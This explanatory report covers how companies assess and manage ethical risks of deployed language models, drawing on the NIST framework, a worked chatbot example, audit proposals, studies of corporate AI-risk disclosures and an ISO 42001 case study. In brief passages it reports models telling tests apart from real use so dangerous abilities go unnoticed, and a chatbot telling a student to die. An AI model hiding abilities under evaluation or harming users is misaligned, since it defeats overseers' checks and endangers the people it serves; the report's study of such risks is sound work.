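# How companies assess and manage the ethical risks of the large language models they deploy

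## What an ethical risk assessment of a language-model application involves

In an ethical risk assessment, an organisation lists the ways a product could wrong or harm people, judges how likely and how serious each one is, and decides what to do about it. The practice is new for products built on large language models, because companies began deploying these models widely to customers and staff only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They took much of the method from older fields such as product safety, data protection and bank supervision.

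A large language model, or simply a model, is a system that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. People almost always use a model through an application, which combines the model with instructions a company has written for it, company data it can look up, and links to other software, such as the system that pays out refunds. Most applications also have filters, which check the model's input or output and block or change some of it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the application to use with its staff or customers. The supplier is the organisation that sells or licenses the model, or the finished application, to the deployer. One firm can be both, but a shop or a hospital usually buys from someone else, so it is responsible for the behaviour of a system whose training it did not see and cannot change.

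An ethical risk is the chance that an application wrongs or harms people, for instance through unfair treatment, false advice, loss of privacy or manipulation, whether or not the company loses by it. Assessing these risks is difficult largely because companies' well-developed methods measure losses to the company, and an application can harm people without causing any.

### One model, many applications

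The risk posed by the same model varies between applications, depending on who relies on its answers, what they stand to lose, whether anybody checks the answers first, and what the application can do without human approval. A model might invent a plausible detail in one answer out of a hundred. In a tool that suggests names for biscuits, this does no harm and may even help. In a tool that drafts letters for a solicitor who reads every one before it goes out, the solicitor will probably catch most of the mistakes. In an application that tells patients whether they can take two medicines together, the same error rate could kill someone.

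Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, trace the difficulty of assessing these models' risks to how developers build them. A developer first trains a model on a huge, general body of text, then the developer or somebody else adapts it to a particular task, often with far less data. Because one organisation releases the model and many others turn it into products, its risks are hard to assess apart from the setting in which people will use it. It is also unclear whether the supplier or the downstream firm should be responsible for a harm.

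A supplier's test results are good evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the application, because the supplier cannot list the harms that might arise in an unfamiliar shop that uses the model. The shop knows its customers but has little idea why the model behaves as it does.

### The steps, and the NIST framework

Guides to risk assessment divide the work differently, but four steps recur: identify, measure, mitigate and monitor.

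To identify risks, a team starts from the intended use and asks what could go wrong for the people it affects. Ready-made lists help. Mökander and colleagues use one by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six entries: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms that arise when people trust a human-seeming system too much, and the environmental impact of computing. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, has nine categories, each with a set of questions such as "How are you going to protect vulnerable users?" The government also wants lawyers, security staff, subject experts and end users to take part, since engineers working alone tend to find mainly engineering risks.

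Measuring means estimating how often each harm would occur and how bad it would be. Because new applications have little history, the UK Government advises teams to combine past records with tests of the model, expert judgement and small trials. Testing covers both ordinary questions and red-teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make the application fail. Passing these tests is somewhat weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

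Under the UK Government's scheme for mitigation, a team can avoid a risk by leaving out the feature, limit it by adding controls, transfer it to another party, or accept it. Transferring and accepting deserve some suspicion when the risk falls on people outside the company. Insurance or a contract can move the financial cost to someone else, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed. When a company accepts a risk to its customers, the customers usually had no say in the decision.

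Monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence after release. The UK Government warns teams that an AI system has "no 'final version' to validate against" because suppliers update models, users find new uses, and the data changes. Catapang (2026) judges in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* that most organisations invest heavily in the release and too little in what follows.

The best-known arrangement of these steps is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023 for voluntary use. It covers risks to individuals, organisations and society, and groups the work under four functions, which roughly match the steps as follows.

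| Step | NIST function | What a shop might do for its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| (runs throughout) | Govern | Name the person who can switch it off; decide how much risk to tolerate |
| Identify | Map | Describe the purpose, the users and what could go wrong for them |
| Measure | Measure | Test refund answers; write down the risks nobody can measure |
| Mitigate | Manage | Add controls, or decide against release |
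| Monitor | Measure and manage | Review live chats and complaints; act on what they reveal |

Govern has no step of its own because it concerns the organisation, including its policies, its lines of responsibility, and whether staff who raise a problem have the standing to get it fixed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers similar ground. NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories of desired outcomes. One of the more useful outcomes is that the organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, which at least keeps them from being overlooked because they have no number attached.

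In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Several of the risks apply directly to customer-facing applications, including "confabulation" (stating falsehoods with confidence), harmful bias, loss of data privacy, and "human-AI configuration", which includes people relying too much on a system or growing attached to it. The last risk on the list comes from the supply chain, when a deployer uses components from other firms without properly checking them.

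The framework has since been under revision. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction now appears above the online text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In April 2026 the agency published a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", and the name reflects politics more than any change of subject. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The draft's diagram still shows the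 four functions.

The functions in NIST's framework have been stable, but the harms a government chooses to name can change with the administration. A hiring tool that disadvantages older applicants does so whichever edition of the framework is current, and a company that bases its list of harms on its own users has less to rewrite when the framework changes. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable, so a company could work through every subcategory in good faith and still release something that most of its customers would have refused if they had known the risks.

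### A worked example

A shop's chatbot might handle 200,000 chats a month. If it gives wrong advice about refunds in 1% of them, and each mistake costs $40, the 2,000 errors cost $80,000 a month. In one chat out of 100,000, or two a month, a customer might reveal that they are in crisis, perhaps thinking of suicide, and the chatbot might respond badly, for example by carrying on about delivery times or agreeing that things are hopeless.

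Expected cost is the number of events multiplied by their average cost. By this measure, the crisis chats outrank the refunds only if the shop estimates the average cost of a chat at more than $40,000, and its estimate might well be lower. If one chat in fifty led to a legal claim, and a claim cost the shop $500,000, the average would be $10,000 per chat and the monthly total $20,000, a quarter of the refund figure. A manager using this measure who could spare one engineer would assign that engineer to refunds.

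Ranking the risks by severity reverses the order. A mishandled crisis can lead to a death, while a refund error normally causes at most a $40 loss, which the shop can pay back.

Ranking risks by severity alone is also impractical, because almost any application can be linked to a death with enough imagination, and a team that investigated every such scenario would never finish. But harm to two people a month is not a remote possibility. One reasonable approach is to require a control for any grave and irreversible harm that could realistically occur, and to rank only the remaining risks by expected harm.

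Many organisations avoid dollar figures and score risks on a grid. Under the UK Government's toolkit, a team gives each risk a likelihood from 1 (below 5%) to 5 (above 80%) and an impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two. The table of likelihood bands fixes no period or unit, and here that matters a good deal. The probability that any one chat becomes a mishandled crisis is 0.001%, which scores 1. The probability that at least one occurs in a month, if chats are independent of each other, is

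1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 86%,

which scores 5. With an impact of 5, the same risk comes out at 5 or at 25. Suppose the team gives a refund error an impact of 2. Counted by the month, refund errors are certain and score 10. So if both risks are counted by the month the crisis chats rank first, 25 to 10, but a team that thinks of refund errors as happening all the time and of the crisis as a one-in-100,000 event will score them 10 and 5 and get the order backwards. It is an easy slip to make. The grid also discards volume: once both harms are almost certain within the month, 2,000 events and two events get the same likelihood score.

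Rare harms are also hard to test for. If the shop's testers replayed 300 ordinary chats, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund error but about a 0.3% chance of seeing a mishandled crisis. They would need some 300,000 ordinary chats for a 95% chance of seeing a mishandled crisis. Testing crisis chats directly is more practical. If one chat in 1,000 involves a person in crisis and the chatbot mishandles one in 100 of those, then 300 test chats written to resemble those of people in crisis would very probably expose the fault. But testers will write those chats only if someone has already identified the risk, so an incomplete list of risks can spoil an otherwise careful assessment.

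So far the example has counted the $40 as a cost without specifying who bears it. If the chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not owe, and the shop honours it, the shop loses $40 and the customer has no complaint. If the chatbot wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund, they lose $40 each and the shop keeps the money. Two thousand such errors would appear in the shop's accounts as $80,000 of additional income. A company that measures harm by its own losses can therefore miss a harm or even count it as a gain.

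The crisis chats have a similar problem, because a person who closes the window in despair is unlikely to complain, and the shop may never learn of it. Yet corporate risk systems mostly measure the organisation's own losses. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a notice about draft guidance on enterprise-wide technology risk, describes the aim of expressing such risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other business risks. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, but it captures harm to others only so far as they can sue, complain or embarrass the firm. The UK Government at least lists financial loss to the organisation separately from risks to people, although a team can merge them again by adding the scores together or weighting them to suit itself.

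### From principles to practice

Companies and governments wrote down what they valued in AI well before they had procedures of this sort. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents from companies, public bodies and other groups and coded their contents. Five principles were common: transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, to whom it applied and how to carry it out, so they agreed less than the counts suggest. For example, two firms can both endorse fairness when one means treating every applicant by the same rule and the other means selecting from each group at similar rates. These standards can conflict, and endorsing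 fairness does not determine which one an application should satisfy.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt (2019) explained why such statements might fail to bind anyone. Many of them resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Medicine relies on four things to make those principles work, and AI development lacks them. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe patients a duty of loyalty, whereas a developer in a company also serves shareholders and clients whose interests may conflict with the user's. Second, doctors' long professional history has given them detailed norms of good conduct. Third, they use tested methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and codes of practice. Fourth, they are legally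 and professionally accountable and can lose their licence, whereas the engineer who wrote the shop's refund instructions does not have one.

The argument is strongest on accountability, where the contrast with medicine is plain and only an outside body can supply what is missing. It is weaker as a forecast. Mittelstadt held that principles were insufficient, not useless, and since 2019 lawmakers and standard-setters have put a number of them into practice. An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines that year, and the EU's legislators later cited the group's seven principles in the preamble to the AI Act, which places legal duties on suppliers and deployers. In a 2023 white paper, the British government announced five principles for regulators. The UK Government's toolkit uses four of them, almost word for word, as categories of questions. The questions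 under fairness include whether the team has tested for bias across combinations of characteristics. Those under contestability and redress include who handles a claim of harm and whether that person has the authority to put it right.

Supervisors have moved in the same direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use these systems (OCC, 2026). The framework covers permitted uses, risk tiers, human control, testing, monitoring and the vetting of suppliers, in much the same sequence as the steps above, but outside examiners do the checking. Such oversight is still the exception. Bengio and colleagues, writing about the most capable general-purpose systems, find that most risk management remains voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of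 it into law.

The reply to Mittelstadt is therefore partly right. Principles have shaped the wording of laws and the headings of checklists, but companies comply because the law or an examiner makes them.

Engineers have also proposed building the constraint into the software process. Catapang, who like Mittelstadt finds that ethics guidelines rarely become engineering practice, would place three gates at each stage from data collection to monitoring: one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural requirements, and one for carbon and water use. The application must reach a set pass mark at each gate before it can go on, and a failure stops the release or restores the previous version. For the shop, this might mean that an update which raised the refund error rate above an agreed limit would never reach customers. Catapang has published the design and criteria for judging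 it, but leaves the trial for later. A company could set the limits wherever it liked, so the gates would enforce only its own standard.

### Auditing the supplier, the model and the application

A company that assesses its own product is not independent, so the usual remedy is an audit. Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a systematic and independent process in which an auditor gathers evidence about an organisation or system, evaluates it, and reports the result to stakeholders. Earlier AI audits mostly examined single applications, such as a recruitment tool. Because one model now underlies many applications, the researchers propose audits at three levels.

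A governance audit examines the model's supplier. The auditor looks at whether its management structures are adequate, who is responsible for what, and whether it has properly documented how it developed the model. A model audit takes place after the initial training and before release. It covers performance, robustness, security against attack and truthfulness, which matter whatever the model is later used for. An application audit examines a particular product. The auditor checks whether its purpose is legal and ethical and whether it does what its makers intended, then follows its effects on users and other groups over time.

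Auditors are meant to use their findings at one level to direct the work at the others, and Mökander and colleagues put more weight on this coordination than on any single audit. A governance audit might reveal that the shop's supplier changes its model without telling customers. The shop should then repeat its tests on a schedule instead of waiting for notice. A model audit might show that the model makes up a policy when it is not given the text of one. The shop would then test refund questions first and make sure the application always supplies the current rules. If the application audit found mishandled crisis chats, the shop should tell the supplier, because other deployers of the same model probably have the same fault and do not know it.

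All this depends on access and cooperation. A small shop can examine its own chatbot, but it has little power to make a large supplier open its records and must often rely on what the supplier chooses to publish. Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave aside who should carry out the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. They acknowledged in 2023 that research had yet to establish whether the mechanisms then available for governing language models were effective. Their proposal as it stands would allow the shop to commission an application audit, learn about the two people a month, and change nothing in response.

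## The largest companies: which AI risks they publicly acknowledge

People outside a company seldom see its risk assessments. Even where the law requires companies to report AI incidents, the reports mostly go to regulators, so the public has to rely on annual reports, ethics principles and published policies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, examined this public record for 200 of the world's largest listed companies. It counted a company as acknowledging an AI risk if the company had publicly recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it described a response. A single sentence in an annual report can be enough. The study covers AI of all kinds, not only language models.

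The researchers studied the 100 largest companies by stock-market value in December 2025 and 100 more chosen at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms connected with AI and its risks. A language model labelled each matching passage with any that applied from a list of 24 risks, taken from a catalogue that combines 74 earlier frameworks. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders somewhat more closely than the coders agreed with each other about whether a passage acknowledged any risk.

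Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% interval from 54% to 70%. This estimate combines the top 100 with a random sample of 100 from the other 900, so each sampled company represents nine. That implies about 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged no risk, since (32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000 ≈ 62%. The top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks out of 24, and the top 1,000 an estimated 1.1.

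### Acknowledged risks and severe risks

To find out whether companies name the risks that matter most, Saeri and colleagues used their earlier survey on the same 24 risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey recruited 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause different degrees of harm by 2030 if organisations took no further AI-specific precautions. The highest degree was catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows some of the risks.

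| Risk | Top 100 acknowledging it | Top 1,000 (estimate) | Experts' probability of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 44% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
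| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Saeri and colleagues found no close agreement between the risks that companies acknowledge most and those that experts fear most. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they have no relation and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They obtained −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The interval is wide because they had only 23 risks to compare, having dropped one for unreliable survey data, so a weak relation in either direction remains possible.

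For most deployers, this mismatch is less damning than it looks. The experts rated concentration of power highly because of what it could do to whole societies, but a supermarket with a chatbot can do little about that risk, and mentioning it in an annual report would not make anyone much safer. Overreliance, which includes customers trusting a chatbot in an emergency, is a fairer test of companies' disclosures because the experts gave deployers a high share of responsibility for it, 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 6 of the top 100 companies acknowledged overreliance, and only 16 acknowledged false information, such as a shop's chatbot giving wrong advice about refunds.

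The researchers also compared the risks companies acknowledged with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was and how much responsibility each role carried. Among the top 100, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point of sector vulnerability on a five-point scale. But even when experts judged a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in it failed to acknowledge the risk 77% of the time. A company's role made no apparent difference. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only 2 acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Experts had assigned these developers almost the maximum responsibility for misalignment, 4.9 out of 5.

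### Risks to the company and risks to other people

The percentages probably make the companies look better than they should, because an acknowledgement can concern harm to the company alone. The "devaluation of human creativity" was among the five most commonly acknowledged risks, at 25% of the top 100. Saeri and colleagues' published examples of it include statements by Disney, Apple and Qualcomm, which are largely about whether the company can protect the copyright in work made with AI and whether it might infringe somebody else's rights. PepsiCo's statement, listed under cyberattacks, is about hackers using AI against PepsiCo. These risks are real, but they differ from the harm that a company's own applications might do to customers or staff.

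US securities law encourages this emphasis. Companies listed in the United States must use their annual filings to describe material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. It also examined the statements of 50 companies closely. These averaged 11 sentences on legal risks from AI, 8 on competition and 5 on harms of wider concern to society, such as bias, fraud and loss of privacy. The largest technology companies often attributed the wider harms to misuse by third parties and rarely to their own decisions.

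The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025 (*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, PR Newswire, 2026). This is compatible with the silence that Saeri and colleagues found. Their sample is global, and a company that warns investors about rivals adopting AI faster has disclosed an AI risk that is not among their 24.

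Companies' filings to investors often omit the types of risk involved in AI incidents, even though harms to other people may eventually reach the company as fines, lawsuits or lost sales. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used the same 24 types of risk to match 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had supplied or deployed the systems. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

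In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk before or after.

Incidents seldom changed what companies disclosed. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them (about 9%). The matching of incidents to disclosures is fairly generous to companies, since almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues used the most lenient rule available, which counted a disclosure of any AI harm as a match, 26% of incidents had none. These results give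 little support to the argument that companies will disclose harms to the public at large in their documents for investors.

### Mitigation without a named risk

Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one mitigation, while 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported mitigations without naming any of the 24 risks. The researchers had planned to link each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but they abandoned the plan because companies rarely gave enough detail. Their method added to the difficulty, because they were using a draft list of mitigation types, which they later revised, and even human coders agreed poorly about which type a passage described.

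If a shop announces that it has a responsible-AI committee and "human oversight", readers cannot tell whether anybody looks at the chats in which customers are in crisis. Microsoft gave a more useful account of one of its tests, which Saeri and colleagues reproduce. Its red team found that a model inferred sensitive attributes from users' voices in 27% of test prompts, and an instruction not to do so reduced the rate to 0.4%. Readers may still question how well the test prompts resembled real use, but the account states the risk, the measure and the result.

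### What silence and disclosure can show

A company that publishes nothing may still manage its risks well. It may want to keep its methods from competitors, or fear that naming a risk will invite criticism. Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 of the companies, asking them to correct errors or supply missing documents, but only 16 responded. The researchers may also have lowered the counts by leaving out model cards, which are documents about individual models, and by searching websites with English keywords, although 111 of the 200 companies have their headquarters outside the United States. The 62% is best read as the share of companies whose public documents would show a diligent outsider no acknowledged AI risk, not as the share that do nothing about risk.

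Disclosure can also mislead because a company can copy a standard warning and change nothing. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% met the study's standard for substantive disclosure, which required a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The gap is large even allowing for the study's strict rule, which graded each report by its most common kind of passage, so one good paragraph among several vague ones would not count. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed any actual harm.

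The sample also has an important gap. Saeri and colleagues chose companies by stock-market value, so they left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately owned and whose models underlie many other companies' applications. The finding about misalignment therefore applies to developers such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, but not necessarily to the private laboratories.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. Some companies in the sample also fund MIT FutureTech or its AI risk programme. A large bank has an interest in future disclosure rules, and reviewing a study's design can affect which questions researchers ask. However, the results are unfavourable to large companies, and anyone can check them against the published data and code.

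### The comparison with climate reporting

Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of AI risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role, and link each mitigation to the risk it addresses. They use climate reporting as a precedent. At first, companies described their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. Then a common framework emerged, and later governments made reporting compulsory. After the UK required listed companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions in 2013, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

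The evidence for such an effect is good, though not conclusive. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026) reviews four main studies of the British rule, whose results range from limited evidence of substantial cuts to a fall of 16%. Witney concludes that the studies suggest a causal link without proving it, and that nobody yet knows why companies responded. The cuts were probably a one-off and were largely confined to emissions from companies' own operations and energy use. The studies provide no evidence that emissions fell among suppliers and customers. This limits the analogy with AI, because a deployer's problem often begins in a supplier's model.

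A more serious difference is that the British rule required companies to report a number. Tonnes of carbon dioxide can be compared between companies and from year to year, and a company with a high figure can improve it by emitting less. Acknowledging that AI may discriminate does not give a company a figure to compare or reduce.

Allmendinger and colleagues mention two relevant precedents. When US law required mine operators to include their safety records in their financial filings, fewer miners were injured. In cybersecurity, however, guidance that US regulators issued in 2011 led companies to disclose risks regardless of their exposure, and the disclosures became less predictive of later breaches. Unlike the mine safety records, these disclosures described what might happen rather than what had happened.

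These cases suggest that requiring companies to publish results is better than requiring them to acknowledge risks. A shop that had to report how many customers it wrongly refused a refund, or how many test chats about a crisis its chatbot mishandled, would have a figure to reduce. It is less certain that the shop would reduce it. According to the study behind the 8% figure, the cuts came mainly from energy efficiency, which can save a company money, but correcting the refund advice would cost the shop $40 for every customer it had been wrongly refusing.

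## TVS Supply Chain Solutions: a management system for an internal assistant

Annual reports reveal little about how a company manages an AI application from week to week, so an inside account is useful even when it is partial. TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK manages supply chains for other firms. Its AI team built Sidekick, an assistant that answers staff questions from company documents. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the assistant and how the company set about governing it under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system here means a company's documented roles, procedures and reviews, not software. Three of the six authors worked for TVS, so this is largely the company's own account.

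### How Sidekick answers a question

A language model is not usually trained on a company's internal documents. Sidekick therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. Every hour, the software collects material from the company's shared files, program code, project records and website, and splits it into passages. A second model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When an employee types a question into Microsoft Teams, Sidekick splits it into separate tasks if necessary, finds the ten passages closest in meaning to each task, and has the language model write an answer from them.

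Sidekick also lists its sources, so an employee who doubts an answer can check it against the document. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but the passage that best matches the question may come from a policy the company has since replaced, or the model may misinterpret the passage. Answers produced without retrieval give the employee no company document to check, and in TVS's figures they were the second most common kind, after answers drawn from the shared files.

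Most wrong answers from such a tool probably waste a few minutes of somebody's time, but one about sick pay or the storage of hazardous goods could do much more harm. A logistics company's shared files may also hold clients' confidential information and staff members' personal details, which colleagues who shouldn't see them could get by asking the tool.

### What the standard requires, and what TVS already had

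The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Its requirements apply to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. TVS began by comparing these requirements with its existing management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. The table shows the result.

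| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the organisation must do | Main new work at TVS? |
|---|---|---|
| Context and scope | Decide which AI systems the management system covers and whose needs matter | No |
| Leadership and roles | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | No |
| Objectives and changes | Set objectives, measurable where practicable, and plan changes | No |
| Support | Provide resources, training and documentation | No |
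| AI risks | Assess risks, treat them, and assess effects on people and society | Yes |
| Monitoring | Measure performance and carry out internal audits | Yes |
| Improvement | Review the system, correct failures and prevent their return | Yes |

The comparison saved effort because ISO's management standards share a common structure. A firm that already controls its documents and trains its staff for security can extend those procedures to AI.

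The risk requirements are the most demanding. A company must set criteria for acceptable risk, assess each risk against them, and choose controls. It then compares its choices with a list of 38 reference controls in an annex to the standard. It may leave controls out, but it must explain each omission in a "statement of applicability". A designated manager must approve the risks that remain.

The company must also carry out an impact assessment of how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It repeats the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. This part of the standard is the closest to ethical risk, but the company still decides how much harm is acceptable, as it does under NIST's framework.

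TVS built its approach to AI risk on its existing information-security process, in which staff periodically score risks by likelihood and impact. This is convenient, but a security assessment mostly concerns threats to information. An assessor using a security checklist could easily miss the risk of Sidekick giving an employee the wrong notice period, because that error involves no attack or data leak. An impact assessment ought to catch such cases. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not describe one for Sidekick, but their paper does not cover implementation in detail, so TVS may have done one.

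The AI team keeps a library of research reviews and case studies on subjects such as reliability, privacy, fairness and regulation, which staff can read in full or ask Sidekick about. This should help the team keep up with the kinds of failure that researchers have found in language models generally, but it doesn't show which of those failures Sidekick has. Asking Sidekick to explain these risks is also slightly circular, because it is a language model itself.

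### Four months of measurements

The monitoring system counts messages and users, and records the average response time and number of messages per session. It also breaks down the messages by department, job title, individual user and type of question.

The assistant received more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025 and more than 250 in May and June, though it is unclear whether these are monthly figures or two-month totals. Conversations rarely averaged more than five questions. On some dates the average response time rose to 46 seconds. The most active users were technology staff, such as developers, and business staff, such as bid managers and business analysts. The heavier users sent between 46 and 253 queries each, while occasional users averaged fewer than 20. If the counts are two-month totals, one person may have sent as much as a third of all the prompts.

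Reyero Lobo and colleagues fairly interpret the figures as continued use, but the numbers seem to have roughly halved. Perhaps the novelty wore off, staff had already asked what they needed to know, or they received bad answers and went back to searching by hand. These indicators cannot distinguish between the explanations, and only the last would be a warning about quality.

In March and April, TVS held 24 half-hour online interviews, all with members of its IT department, and two people independently coded the notes by theme. Sixteen interviewees valued Sidekick for finding company information, often faster than a manual search, and ten found it good at explaining business processes. Thirteen wanted more technical detail, particularly developers working in an old programming language with little documentation. Eleven wanted to do more with AI.

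Eight interviewees raised concerns, some about job security or distrust of AI tools. Interviewees also stressed keeping Sidekick internal, because it might disclose clients' information. The researchers report no major concerns with Sidekick, provided that it had the right information and access levels. That condition is important because wrong information and wrong access levels are the two most obvious ways such an assistant could do harm.

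The choice of IT staff as interviewees limits what the interviews can show, because they are better placed than most employees to spot a bad answer and less likely to depend on one about, say, holiday entitlement. TVS plans further rounds with the groups whose adoption of AI would benefit the company most, but these may not be the groups that a mistake would harm most. Staff may also be reluctant to discuss job security in an interview that their employer has arranged. The published interview guide includes questions about where AI was most unhelpful and about concerns, but none about whether a wrong answer had ever affected the employee's work or anyone else.

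### Indicators that would track harm

Every figure in TVS's monitoring system measures use or speed, so the figures could look excellent even if the assistant were giving bad advice to hundreds of people. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics are a starting point, and suggest adding channels for reporting quality or safety incidents and software that evaluates the model's answers. Their paper also lists six principles common to AI rules around the world, including fairness, privacy and human oversight. Response time partly indicates whether the tool works as expected, but none of the metrics measures fairness, privacy or oversight.

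Sidekick saves each question and answer, so TVS has most of the raw material for better indicators. The following would be reasonable ones.

| Harm | Indicator | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Share of answers that are false, out of date or unsupported by the cited document | Somebody who knows the subject checks a random sample of saved answers |
| Leaks | Number of times a user obtains text that he or she has no right to open | Testers request restricted files from accounts with different access rights |
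| Unfair treatment | Difference in error rates or advice between groups of staff | Testers ask the same question in fluent and halting English, or change only the name or job grade |
| Harms nobody foresaw | Reports per 1,000 prompts, and days taken to resolve each | Staff use a button beside each answer, or a confidential channel |

The last indicator is ambiguous, because a rise in reports can mean that staff have learned where to send them. The error rate is more dependable, and at Sidekick's scale it would be easy to measure. March to June 2025 had 82 working days in England, so the published figures imply at least nine prompts a day if they are two-month totals, or 18 if they are monthly. One person could check every answer. Checking 300 answers would take three to seven weeks at those rates. If the checkers found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was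 below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the shop's refund errors. They should keep a separate count for answers given without retrieval, where errors are probably more common.

Monitoring also creates a risk. TVS can see how many questions each named employee has asked, and it keeps their text. Employees might reasonably hesitate to ask about redundancy pay or the grievance procedure when their employer holds the logs, and a manager might be tempted to use low counts in an appraisal. Department totals would serve most of the purposes TVS describes.

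ISO/IEC 42001 permits indicators like TVS's because it lets each organisation decide what it needs to monitor. But other provisions encourage companies to measure harm. A company must verify that its treatments for the risks it has identified are effective, so usage counts would not be enough if TVS listed wrong advice to staff as a risk needing treatment. This requirement does not cover risks the company never identified. The reference controls also include a way for affected people to report adverse impacts.

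### Ethics work inside other companies

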